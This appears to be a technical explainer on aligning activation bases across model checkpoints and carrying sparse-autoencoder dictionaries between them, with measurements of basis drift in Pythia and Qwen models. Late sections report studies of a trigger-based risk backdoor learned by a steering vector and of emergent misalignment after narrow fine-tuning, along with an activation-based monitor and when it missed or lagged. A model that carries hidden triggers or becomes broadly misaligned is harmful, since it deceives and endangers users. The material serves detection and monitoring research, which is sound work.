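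Standardizing each coordinate depends on the basis, which may have changed between checkpoints. Suppose A's activations have variances of 9 and 1 along two uncorrelated coordinates. Standardizing makes this cloud of points round. If B's activations are the same cloud rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 5, and standardizing leaves a correlation of 0.8 between them, so B's cloud stays elongated. No rotation can map B's elongated cloud onto A's round one, even though a rotation matched the two exactly before standardizing.

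**Whitening** rescales activations along their principal axes so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This can completely hide a stretch between the two checkpoints' activations. If X_b equals X_a times any invertible matrix, the whitened sets differ only by an orthogonal map, and Procrustes fits them perfectly. A perfect fit after whitening is therefore evidence that the original activations are linearly related, but not that they are related by a rotation.

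Undoing the whitening can also magnify errors in directions with little variance. Sweeney trained an SAE on Qwen2.5-1.5B and applied it to the version of the model trained on mathematics. The reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the mean scores 1, was 0.673 with no alignment, 1.115 with an ordinary Procrustes rotation, and 5.210 with a map that whitened, rotated and unwhitened. Sweeney attributes the last result to badly conditioned whitening scales.

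### First tokens and outliers

Least squares gives long vectors more weight. A token's contribution to the trace is the product of the lengths of its activation vectors at the two checkpoints and the cosine between those vectors, so a token whose vectors are 20 times the usual length at both checkpoints counts 400 times as much. In many transformers, the first token of a sequence has far larger activations than the rest, often in nearly the same direction regardless of the text.

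Suppose the example had a fourth token, with the activation (20, 0) at both checkpoints, and no doubling in size. The other three activations still turn by 30 degrees, but after centring, the Procrustes fit returns a rotation of only about 1 degree. This rotation matches the long vector almost perfectly and leaves each of the others nearly as far from its counterpart at the other checkpoint as before.

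The fit can also fail in the opposite way, when the outlier has changed direction and the ordinary tokens haven't. A high explained variance doesn't rule out either problem, because the outlier also dominates the total variance.

Researchers usually leave tokens with unusually long activation vectors out of the fit. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) masks all special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. Sweeney's SAE test excludes the first two positions of each 1,024-token sequence and the longest 1% of activations. Dividing each token's activation vector by its length also works. The map may not hold for excluded tokens, so features that activate mainly on first tokens need a separate check.

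### Affine maps and ridge regression

An affine map replaces the rotation with an unrestricted matrix M and a shift t, so that each activation x from B becomes xM + t. Ridge regression fits it by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on large entries. For centred activations the solution is

M = (X_bᵀX_b + λI)⁻¹ X_bᵀX_a, with t = μ_a − μ_b M

where μ_a and μ_b are the mean activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares.

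A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 free parameters, and an affine map has 512² + 512 = 262,656. The affine map has 512 weights and a constant for each output coordinate, so it can match any 512 tokens exactly if their activations at B are linearly independent, even if the two checkpoints have nothing in common. A rotation overfits less severely, but with 512 unrelated random activations, the best rotation and scale still explain about 56% of the variance. Both maps would explain less of the variance on new text.

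An affine map can still do better than a rotation on new text, because it can describe more kinds of difference. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, two models from separate pretraining runs, on text held out from the fit. The explained variance was −0.97 with no alignment, 0.15 with a rotation and 0.47 with an affine map fitted by ridge regression. Sweeney chose the ridge penalty λ by splitting the fitting text again, so the test text did not influence it. The same flexibility also lets an affine map absorb real changes in the model.

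The ridge penalty also shrinks some directions more than others. Along a principal direction in which B's squared activations sum to s, it multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ), which halves the coefficient when s equals λ. A map fitted between two identical checkpoints would therefore halve a decoder direction's component along that principal direction, but leave its component nearly unchanged along one where s is much larger than λ. If the two components were equal, the mapped decoder direction would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the original. Penalizing the distance between M and the identity matrix instead removes this problem for checkpoints that share a basis. The solution becomes (X_bᵀX_b + λI)⁻¹(X_bᵀX_a + λI), which is exactly the identity when the activations are identical.

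Regression maps fitted in opposite directions also generally aren't inverses of each other. If a standardized coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, the best slope is 0.8 both from A to B and from B to A, so a round trip multiplies the coordinate by 0.64 instead of 1. With Procrustes, the transpose of the best rotation from A to B is the best rotation from B to A.

Chen and colleagues train a map in each direction, fitting the two together by gradient descent rather than ridge regression. An SAE needs both maps. The training adds a penalty when a round trip fails to return the original activation. Sending Pythia-70m's activations to Pythia-160m and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss only from 3.60 to 3.62.

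### Carrying a dictionary through the map

To use B's SAE in A's coordinates, take an activation from A, map it back to B, run the SAE and map the reconstruction forward to A. The whole sequence collapses into a single new SAE with these parameters, in the notation introduced for SAEs above:

| Part of the SAE | Scaled rotation: x becomes α(x − μ_b)R + μ_a | Affine map: x becomes xM + t |
| --- | --- | --- |
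| Decoder direction dᵢ | α dᵢR | dᵢM |
| Encoder direction eᵢ | eᵢR / α | eᵢ(M⁻¹)ᵀ |
| Decoder bias b | α(b − μ_b)R + μ_a | bM + t |
| Encoder bias cᵢ | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The decoder bias b is a position in activation space, so it is mapped the same way as an activation, including the shift t. The shift cancels for decoder directions because they are differences between positions. The encoder uses the inverse of M because it has to undo the map before computing feature activations. If an SAE doesn't subtract b before encoding, its encoder bias has to correct for the shift and becomes cᵢ − eᵢ(M⁻¹)ᵀ · t.

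A rotation's inverse is its transpose, so (R⁻¹)ᵀ = R, and R maps both the encoder and decoder directions. Sweeney proves that an SAE transformed by a signed permutation has the same feature activations, reconstruction error and sparsity penalty on the transformed activations as the original SAE has on the original activations. The proof uses only RRᵀ = I, so it holds for every rotation and reflection. If the map also includes a scale factor α, researchers who want decoder directions of length 1 can use dᵢR and eᵢR, and the encoder biases and feature activations then scale by α.

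An affine map can change the angles between features. Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and encoder directions equal to these. Stretching the first axis by 2 moves the decoder directions to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.6. The inverse moves the encoder directions to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose cosine is −0.6. The features still work without interfering with each other because each encoder direction remains at right angles to the other feature's decoder direction, as in (0.5, 1) · (2, −1) = 0.

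Transforming the encoder by M instead of its inverse breaks the SAE. If the diagonals in the example are scaled to length 1 and only the first feature is active, with an activation of 1, the stretched activation vector is (1.41, 0.71). The correct encoder returns 1 and 0. An encoder transformed by M, like the decoder, returns 2.5 and 1.5, so the second feature activates when it should be 0.

When researchers rescale the stretched decoder directions back to length 1, they must also scale each feature's activation by its own factor. In a TopK SAE, this can change which k activations are largest, so they have to select the top k before rescaling the activations.

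SAEs that normalize their own inputs are harder to transfer with an alignment map. Chen and colleagues excluded a published set of GPT-2 SAEs because those SAEs apply a LayerNorm-style normalization, while the maps connect raw activations. Such normalization limits which maps can be used, just as the model's own norms do.

This algebra is exact for any invertible map, even one that aligns the networks poorly. Truong and Phan showed this with small classifiers of handwritten digits. They used the same rules to map one network's final layer, including its biases, into another network's coordinates. The mapped layer reproduced its original outputs to within rounding error on its own network's activations, also mapped into the new coordinates, but its outputs were off by about 13% on the other network's real activations. The first test checks only the code, so the second is needed to measure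 how well the two networks correspond.

Chen and colleagues' carried SAEs show a larger gap, with the share of unexplained variance rising from 17% in Pythia-70m to 52% in Pythia-160m. Part of that loss comes from the difference in width, since a dictionary from a 512-dimensional stream can span only 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions. Two checkpoints of one model have the same width, so this part of the loss doesn't occur between them.

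### Directions that the activations don't determine

The Procrustes solution maximizes s₁Z₁₁ + … + s_d Z_dd. If a singular value sᵢ is zero, its term is zero for any rotation. If several are zero, R can turn the corresponding directions among themselves in any way without changing the error. The software still returns a complete orthogonal matrix, but the part that acts on these directions depends on an arbitrary choice in the decomposition routine.

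The data don't fully determine the rotation whenever there are fewer tokens than dimensions, and the same can happen with plenty of tokens if the activations occupy only part of the space. In the digit classifiers that Truong and Phan studied, each layer had 512 dimensions, but after long training the activations varied measurably in only 45 to 50 of them. With 50, the other 462 dimensions are free to rotate among themselves, so 106,491 of the rotation's 130,816 parameters (81%) are arbitrary.

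Truong and Phan tested whether this mattered by keeping the determined part of the rotation and replacing the rest at random. The carried classifier's outputs didn't change, so the 13% error had another source. This result may not carry over to a dictionary, which may have features in the undetermined directions, because their classifier took almost nothing from those directions. For example, if a feature responds to Korean and the text used for the fit contains none, R is arbitrary on the part of the feature's decoder direction that appears only in activations from Korean text. Part of the cosine after alignment is therefore arbitrary too.

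Language-model activations vary little in many directions, though their variance is rarely exactly zero. Noise in X_bᵀX_a can falsely rotate two directions into each other by an amount proportional to 1/(sᵢ + sⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the directions' singular values. A pair with singular values of 1 is therefore 100 times as sensitive to noise as a pair with values of 100. A weak direction paired with a strong one is fairly insensitive, because the sum is still large. Refitting the rotation on different text checks for this problem directly, since the cosines of badly determined features will vary between fits.

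Undetermined directions also affect the most common measure of how far a basis has moved, ‖R − I‖, which is the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, this distance is about 32. If the activations vary in only 50 dimensions, with no rotation in any of them, and the software fills in the other 462 at random, the distance is still about 30.4. A researcher who looked only at this number would wrongly conclude that the basis had been scrambled.

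Brain imaging has the same problem, because a scan has far more measured locations than time points. *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data* (2020) makes the solution unique with a prior that pulls it towards no rotation, and *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* (2022) uses one that discourages mixing distant locations in the brain. For two checkpoints, the simplest version adds κ‖R − I‖² to the squared error, where κ sets the strength of the pull. The derivation is the same as before, except that X_bᵀX_a + κI replaces X_bᵀX_a. Directions with singular values far below κ then stay where they are, while the data determine the rotation of those with singular values far above it.

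The identity map, which applies no rotation, is a reasonable default for two checkpoints of one training run because both started from the same weights. For models that started from different random weights, it is as arbitrary as any other choice. Even within one run, a prior that favors the identity will underestimate any real rotation among directions that are barely active on the text used to fit the map.

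## How far does the basis move during training?

Few direct measurements exist, and the main one for pretraining comes from a single run of a small model, Pythia-70m. In that run, the rotation that best aligns an early checkpoint with the last one is about half as far from the identity as a random rotation would be. Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep their coordinates. Theory is of limited help because how training affects the basis depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

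### Why gradient descent can turn the basis only slowly

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues proved in *Neural Mechanics* (2020) that if a continuous change to the weights leaves the loss the same, the gradient has no component along that change. Their worked examples are shifts and rescalings, but the result also covers rotations of the residual stream.

Take an RMSNorm transformer with its gains absorbed, and collect every weight vector that touches the stream: the embeddings, the rows of the reader matrices and the columns of the writer matrices. A change of basis multiplies each of these vectors vₖ by the same rotation. If the rotation is very small, vₖ moves by Avₖ, where A is an antisymmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A). With gₖ as the gradient for vₖ, zero slope means

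g₁ · Av₁ + g₂ · Av₂ + … = 0 for every antisymmetric A

This holds only if the matrix g₁v₁ᵀ + g₂v₂ᵀ + … is symmetric. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes vₖ to vₖ − ηgₖ, so a Procrustes fit between the weights before and after the step decomposes the matrix

(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …) − η(g₁v₁ᵀ + g₂v₂ᵀ + …)

Both sums are symmetric, and for a small enough step the whole matrix also has only positive eigenvalues. Its singular value decomposition then has U = V, so the best rotation is R = UVᵀ = I, and a single step contains no rotation. This is also true when the gradient comes from a small, noisy batch of text, because each batch's loss has the same symmetry, and when there is weight decay, which shrinks every vₖ towards zero without changing its direction.

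A net rotation can still build up over many such steps. The condition on the gradients is the same as zero angular momentum in mechanics, and a falling cat with zero angular momentum can still turn over by changing shape.

Two weight vectors in a plane can do the same. The condition requires their turns, each multiplied by the vector's squared length, to add up to zero. Suppose both have length 1, and the first turns by 10 degrees while the second turns by −10. The first then doubles in length, so its turns count four times as much. To reverse the 20-degree change in the angle between them, the first turns back by 4 degrees and the second forward by 16. Once the first shrinks to its original length, the lengths and the angle between the vectors are the same as at the start, but both vectors have turned by 6 degrees.

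Gradient descent wouldn't follow this exact loop while the loss is still falling, because the loop ends at the same loss where it started. But training can still cause some rotation in this way while also making real changes to the model.

Finite steps and weight decay matter here mainly because they change the lengths of weight vectors. Kunin and colleagues derive a conserved quantity for each of their symmetries, such as the length of a weight vector whose scale doesn't affect the loss, and show that finite steps lengthen such a vector while weight decay shortens it. For rotations, the corresponding quantity is zero whatever the weights are, so conserving it doesn't constrain them. Momentum is a more direct cause of rotation because it reuses old gradients, which had no rotational component at the earlier weights but may have one at the current weights.

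Noise can keep rotating the basis after training has converged. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) simulated a one-layer network with 50 inputs and 30 outputs and kept training it long after it had converged. The network kept representing the same subspace of its input, but its responses to a given stimulus slowly rotated. The noise came from the part of the input that the network had learned to ignore, and the drift was faster when that part had more variance or more dimensions.

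In the simplest networks that Pashakhanloo analyses, the rate of drift scales with the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower. If transformers behaved similarly, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training would nearly stop this kind of drift. However, these networks have only one or two layers, so the results can't be used to estimate the amount of drift in Pythia.

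### Adam has preferred coordinates

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, not plain gradient descent. Adam divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size. It computes this estimate by squaring each gradient coordinate separately, an operation that doesn't commute with rotation.

Adam's first step depends on the basis because it keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. If the gradient is (2, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). In a copy of the model rotated by 30 degrees, the gradient is (1.23, 1.87), and the step is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotated back into the original coordinates, that second step is proportional to (1.37, 0.37). The two models may therefore compute different functions after the step, even though they computed the same function before it.

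Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorts optimizers by whether a rotated copy of a model stays a rotated copy during training. It does under gradient descent and under Muon, a newer optimizer that sets every nonzero singular value of its update matrix to 1. Under Adam, it does only if the rotation is a signed permutation, because Adam scales each coordinate's update using that coordinate's squared gradients, which move with the coordinate when it is reordered and don't change when its sign flips.

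Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair saw the same data in the same order, and their starting weights differed only by a rotation inside the attention heads, which has no effect on the output. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair whose starting weights differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Pairs trained with gradient descent never diverged more than the control pair did. Pairs trained with Muon diverged later in training, but so did their controls, which suggests that numerical error was the cause. Singh did not test rotations of the residual stream, though the algebra is the same for a model whose gains are absorbed into its weights. Gains kept as separate parameters single out particular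 coordinates under any optimizer.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" (Anthropic, 2023) tentatively attributes the special role of some residual-stream coordinates in trained models to Adam's per-coordinate scaling.

By Singh's criterion, no direction in the residual stream is special to Muon, so rotating the starting weights rotates the entire run. The basis can still turn during that run, so the criterion doesn't show that Muon keeps it still. Adam's updates can contain a rotation even in a single step, because rescaling the gradient's coordinates breaks the symmetry in the argument above. But Adam's preference for particular coordinates might also help anchor the basis, and theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

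### Pythia-70m between steps 3,000 and 143,000

McCann measured the movement at layer 3 of one Pythia-70m model, between a checkpoint about 2% of the way through training and the final one. The SAE's explained variance was 0.907 at its own checkpoint. At the other checkpoint, it was −0.86 without alignment and 0.73 after rotation. Rotation therefore closed 90% of the gap, but it left almost three times as much variance unexplained as at the SAE's own checkpoint.

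The fitted rotation R was at a distance of ‖R − I‖ = 16.81 from the identity. This number is easier to interpret as an angle. A rotation in many dimensions turns different planes by different angles, and the distance depends only on the average cosine of those angles:

‖R − I‖² = 2d(1 − average cosine)

With d = 512, the average cosine is 0.72. If every plane turned by the same amount, the angle would be about 44 degrees. The distance would be the same if 371 dimensions stayed fixed and the other 141 were scrambled at random, but the effect on a comparison of features would be very different.

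The final basis is much closer to the early one than chance would produce. The rotation between them is 16.81 from the identity, while nearly all rotations in 512 dimensions are about 32 from it, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the share within 16.81 is practically zero. McCann divides 16.81 by 32 and concludes that drift within a run covers about half the volume of rotations that separates independent runs. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the same experiments, he describes it as half the orthogonal group. In both places, he treats a ratio of distances as a ratio of volumes.

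Some of the improvement from −0.86 to 0.73 may not come from rotation. McCann centred the activations to fit R, but reports no control that corrects only the mean or the overall scale. He describes no held-out text for the fit, and he trained and evaluated the SAEs on the same text, only 256 sequences of 256 tokens. If the fit used all of that text, overfitting of R is probably a minor problem, because there are far more activation values than free parameters in R. The larger limitation is that the result covers one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work and asks for a systematic sweep.

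### The toy model and the independent runs

The same experiments include a much smaller transformer, with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It reads strings of brackets, tracks how deeply they are nested and flags invalid ones. McCann compared steps 30,000 and 58,000 of one run at seven sites in the stream. He also compared bracket models trained from different random seeds, and did the same with nine public versions of Pythia-70m. The average cosines in the table are calculated from the distances.

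| Comparison | EV unaligned | EV after rotation | ‖R − I‖ | Distance if random | Average cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m, one run, layer 3 | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.0 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 (mean) | 32.0 | 0.00 |
| Toy, one run | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.3 | 0.93 to 0.16 |
| Toy, different seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.3 | 0.09 to 0.01 |

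Different seeds should give unrelated bases when the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution with equal variances, because any rotated copy of those weights is just as likely. Two checkpoints of one run share their starting weights, and in both models their bases stayed closer to each other than the bases of independent runs did.

After rotation, two Pythia models from different seeds matched better than the two checkpoints of a single run. Both of those models had finished training, whereas the checkpoint at step 3,000 had completed only 2% of its training steps. Some of the mismatch that remains at 0.73 may therefore be real change in the model, which no rotation should remove.

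McCann makes the stronger claim that the cross-seed rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. He bases this partly on their eigenvalues, whose angles are spread around the circle as a random rotation's would be. This is weak evidence, because a map that shifts every coordinate along by one place is not random but also has evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann separately rules out maps close to a permutation, but many other structured maps would pass both tests.

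### Is the difference really a rotation?

The fitted rotations differ a great deal between layers, so the two toy checkpoints differ by more than a change of basis with no effect on function, which would require one rotation to fit every layer. The distance falls steadily with depth, from 10.4 at the input to about 3 at the late sites. McCann interprets this as real drift at the input that the output weights damp at later layers.

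At the input, the rotation is nearly random, with a distance of 10.4 in 64 dimensions, yet the SAE scored at least 0.90 without alignment. Both can be true if most of the rotation acts on directions that the activations never use.

The toy model's design makes it likely that some of its apparent drift at the input is an artefact of the Procrustes fit. Only nine tokens occur in its data, and they contribute at most 8 dimensions of variation after centring. The fixed position signal adds at most 6 more. At least 50 of the 64 input dimensions therefore have no variation, and Procrustes can rotate them arbitrarily. If the other 14 hadn't moved and the software chose a random rotation for the rest, the distance would be 10.0. Almost all of the apparent drift at the input could therefore come from the fit. Undetermined directions may also inflate the distance of 16.81 for Pythia.

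Explained variance can also be high on data that contains none of the model's features. When McCann gave the toy model's SAEs random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the SAEs' explained variance was between 0.94 and 0.98 at the internal sites. A score of 0.98 after rotation therefore shows that the aligned activations have roughly the right spread in each direction, but it is very weak evidence that the features match. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia.

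Feature activations provide a better test. McCann ran the same SAE on two models' activations for the same text and correlated each feature's activations across tokens. Between Pythia seeds, the average correlation at each site was 0.01 to 0.08 without alignment and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Even a correlation of 0.44 explains only about a fifth of the variance in a feature's activation. Depending on the site, 15% to 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. In the toy model, correlations after alignment were 0.27 to 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 for a model compared with itself. All these comparisons are between seeds, so they don't show how well features survived within the Pythia run.

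A rotation alone doesn't account for the differences in weights either. Rotating a model's basis should apply the same rotation to its reader and writer weights. For toy models trained from different seeds, McCann searched for a rotation that would make the weights match, allowing for reorderings of heads and neurons and the other symmetries inside blocks. In the best fits, the worst-matching weight matrix had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, and his threshold for a match was 0.001. Fitting weights and activations together didn't help. When he used one model to predict the effects of disabling parts of the other, the predictions correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects. A rotation can align two models' activations well even when the models compute them differently.

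McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In toy models that shared frozen input and output weights, a vector for nesting depth worked equally well across seeds, while another needed about four times the dose. On Pythia, three vectors from one seed changed other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as their own model's. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but he measured it as a divergence between predictions, which can't show a reversal because it is never negative. He doesn't report whether rotating the vectors first would fix the problem.

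Another result is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and found that, without any alignment, the best-matching decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If the bases were random rotations of each other and the SAEs had learned the same features, those cosines should be near the chance maximum of about 0.16. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoder directions match across seeds while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but rotating the stream moves decoder directions just as much as encoder directions.

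A more mundane explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights and training on so little text barely moved their decoders. In that case, we could learn almost nothing about the language models from the cosines. McCann doesn't state how he initialized the SAEs, but the released code should show it. Until someone checks, these cosines are poor evidence either for shared features or against a rotation.

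### Fine-tuned models keep their coordinates

Sweeney's evidence on fine-tuning, from larger models, suggests much less movement. He matched coordinates between related models by correlating their activations, allowing for sign flips, and counted how many had the same coordinate in the other model as their best match. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% did. The figure was 100% for three other models and their instruction-tuned versions (Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B), and for TinyLlama and two variants trained further on Chinese text or on mathematics and code. Less than 1% would match this way by chance.

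The few exceptions may be fitting errors. In the mathematics comparison, the fit gave 29 coordinates a negative sign, and none of those matches recurred on all four text samples Sweeney tried.

Models retain enough of their parent's basis to reveal their ancestry. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all its coordinates matched that parent's. Between 90% and 92% matched those of other members of the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, and 0.2% matched those of Qwen2-1.5B, which came from a separate pretraining run.

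These percentages describe which coordinates correspond, but not how similar their values are. In the comparison with 96.2% retention, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. A coordinate can change a lot and still resemble its earlier version more than it resembles any of the 1,535 others.

For the same reason, Sweeney's results don't contradict the 16.81 for Pythia. High retention rules out a scrambled basis but not a moderate rotation. If a rotation with an average cosine of 0.72 spread its effect evenly over 512 uncorrelated coordinates, each coordinate would correlate at about 0.72 with its original and about 0.03 with any other, so a matching test would report 100% retention.

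Sweeney reports a more comparable figure for the DeepSeek model and its parent. The best rotation between them scored 0.966 for closeness to a signed permutation, where 1 is an exact match. Since every coordinate matched itself, that signed permutation is presumably the identity, which would make 0.966 the average cosine of the rotation angles. This corresponds to a uniform rotation of about 15 degrees, compared with 44 degrees for Pythia between steps 3,000 and 143,000. The comparison is rough because the models, layers and preprocessing all differ, but one would expect less movement during fine-tuning. Less movement is also consistent with the earlier result that Sweeney's SAE worked better on the mathematics model without alignment than with a rotation.

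Separately pretrained models may not be completely unrelated either. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney found that 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. Ten of those pairs had opposite signs. When he perturbed the two coordinates of each such pair in their respective models, with the signs reversed as fitted, the resulting shifts in the models' token scores had an average correlation of 0.185, compared with −0.010 without the reversal. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that a few coordinates have similar roles in both models, which a uniformly random rotation between runs would not produce. A test on the whole rotation matrix could easily miss such a small group.

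These results don't show how the basis moved between two distant checkpoints. The Pythia basis might have done most of its rotation soon after step 3,000, while the learning rate was high, or rotated steadily until the end of training. Sweeney follows fine-tuning runs by composing maps between closely spaced checkpoints, but those maps are signed permutations, which can't represent a gradual rotation.

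## When does alignment erase real change?

Alignment erases real change when the activations rotate between checkpoints but the layers that read them don't change to match. The rotation then changes the model's behaviour, but a Procrustes fit removes it anyway, because the fit uses only activations and returns the same rotation whether or not those layers have changed.

Suppose checkpoint B's activations are checkpoint A's activations after some change T. If the class of maps used for alignment includes one that reverses T, the best fit reverses T exactly, and the aligned activations show no difference. Alignment therefore removes every change that its class of maps can reverse, whether or not the change affected what the model does.

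*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reviews an argument for ignoring all invertible linear differences between networks because a following linear layer could reverse any of them. When comparing two checkpoints, it matters whether the following layers actually reversed the change, and this can't be determined from activations alone.

### Two features exchange directions

Suppose a model has a feature for French text with decoder direction (1, 0) and one for legal text with direction (0, 1). A later layer with reader weights (1, 0) raises the probability of French words. On a French legal document, the features have activations 2 and 1, so the stream is (2, 1) and the reader outputs 2.

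By checkpoint B, the writer weights have exchanged the two directions, but the reader is still (1, 0). The same document now gives (1, 2), and the reader outputs 1. On legal text in English, the layer now promotes French words. (Normalization doesn't affect the comparison, because both vectors have the same length.)

Procrustes finds the map that swaps the coordinates back, so the explained variance and both aligned decoder cosines are 1. The raw cosine for each feature is 0, which is the correct result here. Forbidding reflections wouldn't solve the problem, because two such swaps together make a rotation.

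A small fitted rotation can still erase a real change. In 512 dimensions, a map that swaps two coordinates and leaves the rest alone is at a Frobenius distance of only 2 from the identity, compared with about 32 for a random rotation.

The match is perfect only if both directions are orthogonal to all the other features. If they overlap with others, the fit removes only part of the exchange and can spread some of the rest onto features that didn't change.

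### Fine-tuning adds the same vector to every token

If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, checkpoint B's mean activation also shifts by v. Centring subtracts this shift, so the two sets of activations become identical and the best rotation is the identity. The SAE's decoder directions needn't change, because its decoder bias can absorb v. Mapping the dictionary back to A then replaces B's mean with A's in that bias, which removes v there too. Yet an RMSNorm model usually behaves differently after such a shift.

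Real fine-tuning can come close to this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to frozen weights. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk. They restricted the LoRA adapter to one layer and compared the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter added positive or negative multiples of a single direction almost everywhere.

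Wang and colleagues trained vectors directly, and these did as well as LoRA or better on every task without a backdoor. On the backdoor task, a single fixed vector taught the model to take risks only when a trigger was present, so a constant change in activations can cause a change in behaviour that depends on the input. However, the vectors applied only at particular tokens, so centring over a whole text would remove only part of them.

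Reinforcement learning gives a cleaner example. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained one constant vector per layer. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 1.51% to 51.39%, while training all the weights reached 44.48%. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, full training did better, reaching 70.44% against 65.27% for the vectors.

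In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at the last layer only. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. On any text, adding this vector shifts the final activations by the same amount, so centring would make them identical to those without it. The improvement was real but fairly shallow, since adding "To" to the end of each prompt produced about three quarters of it.

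A vector that is constant across tokens at an earlier layer doesn't stay constant, because later layers respond to it differently on each token. In the same experiments, the cosine between one token's shift and the average shift was at least 0.8 one layer later and fell further at greater depths, but never below 0.3. Centring at a later layer would therefore remove only the part of the shift that tokens share.

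### What the mean reveals about fine-tuning

The vector that centring removes can be the most informative part of the comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching false facts about baking (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into related words and added them to the model's activations as it wrote.

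An AI agent with access to the results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. To test whether the offset mattered, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the offset's direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, which suggests the offset is a form of overfitting.

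These offsets seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training, and mixing in an equal amount of pretraining data largely hid the purpose of the fine-tuning from the agents. For narrowly fine-tuned models, though, two common precautions risk removing the signal. Leaving out the first tokens discards some of the positions where the researchers found it, and centring removes what the remaining positions share.

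Offsets also predict harmful behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to detect it from average activations alone. In each original model, they found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations at the last token of 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. They then used a regression model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

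The test used 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, covering four models and three datasets that were not used to fit the regression. In 217 of the checkpoints, more than 6% of answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251 (2.0%). It missed 43.9% when seven random directions replaced the trait directions, and 24.0% when it used only the length of the average shift.

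Centring each checkpoint would set all seven numbers to zero, leaving the monitor with no information. However, the result doesn't show that the shift causes the misalignment. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, the monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in only 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4.

A large shift can also be harmless. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned models on matched pairs of dangerous and harmless answers about extreme sports. In the Llama model, training on the harmless answers moved the average 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones did, but no model trained on harmless answers gave misaligned responses more than 0.46% of the time.

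### One feature doubles in strength

Now suppose the first feature doubles in strength, so that (2, 1) becomes (4, 1). An affine map that halves the first coordinate restores the original activations exactly. If a researcher applies this map before running A's SAE, the feature activations are 2 and 1 again. Without the map, they are 4 and 1, which correctly shows the change.

Decoder cosines can't reveal that a feature's activations have doubled, with or without alignment, because researchers usually fix decoder directions at length 1. The doubling appears only in the activations, which the affine map scales back down. The fitted map still contains the change as a singular value of 0.5, but a researcher who looks only at the aligned features won't see it.

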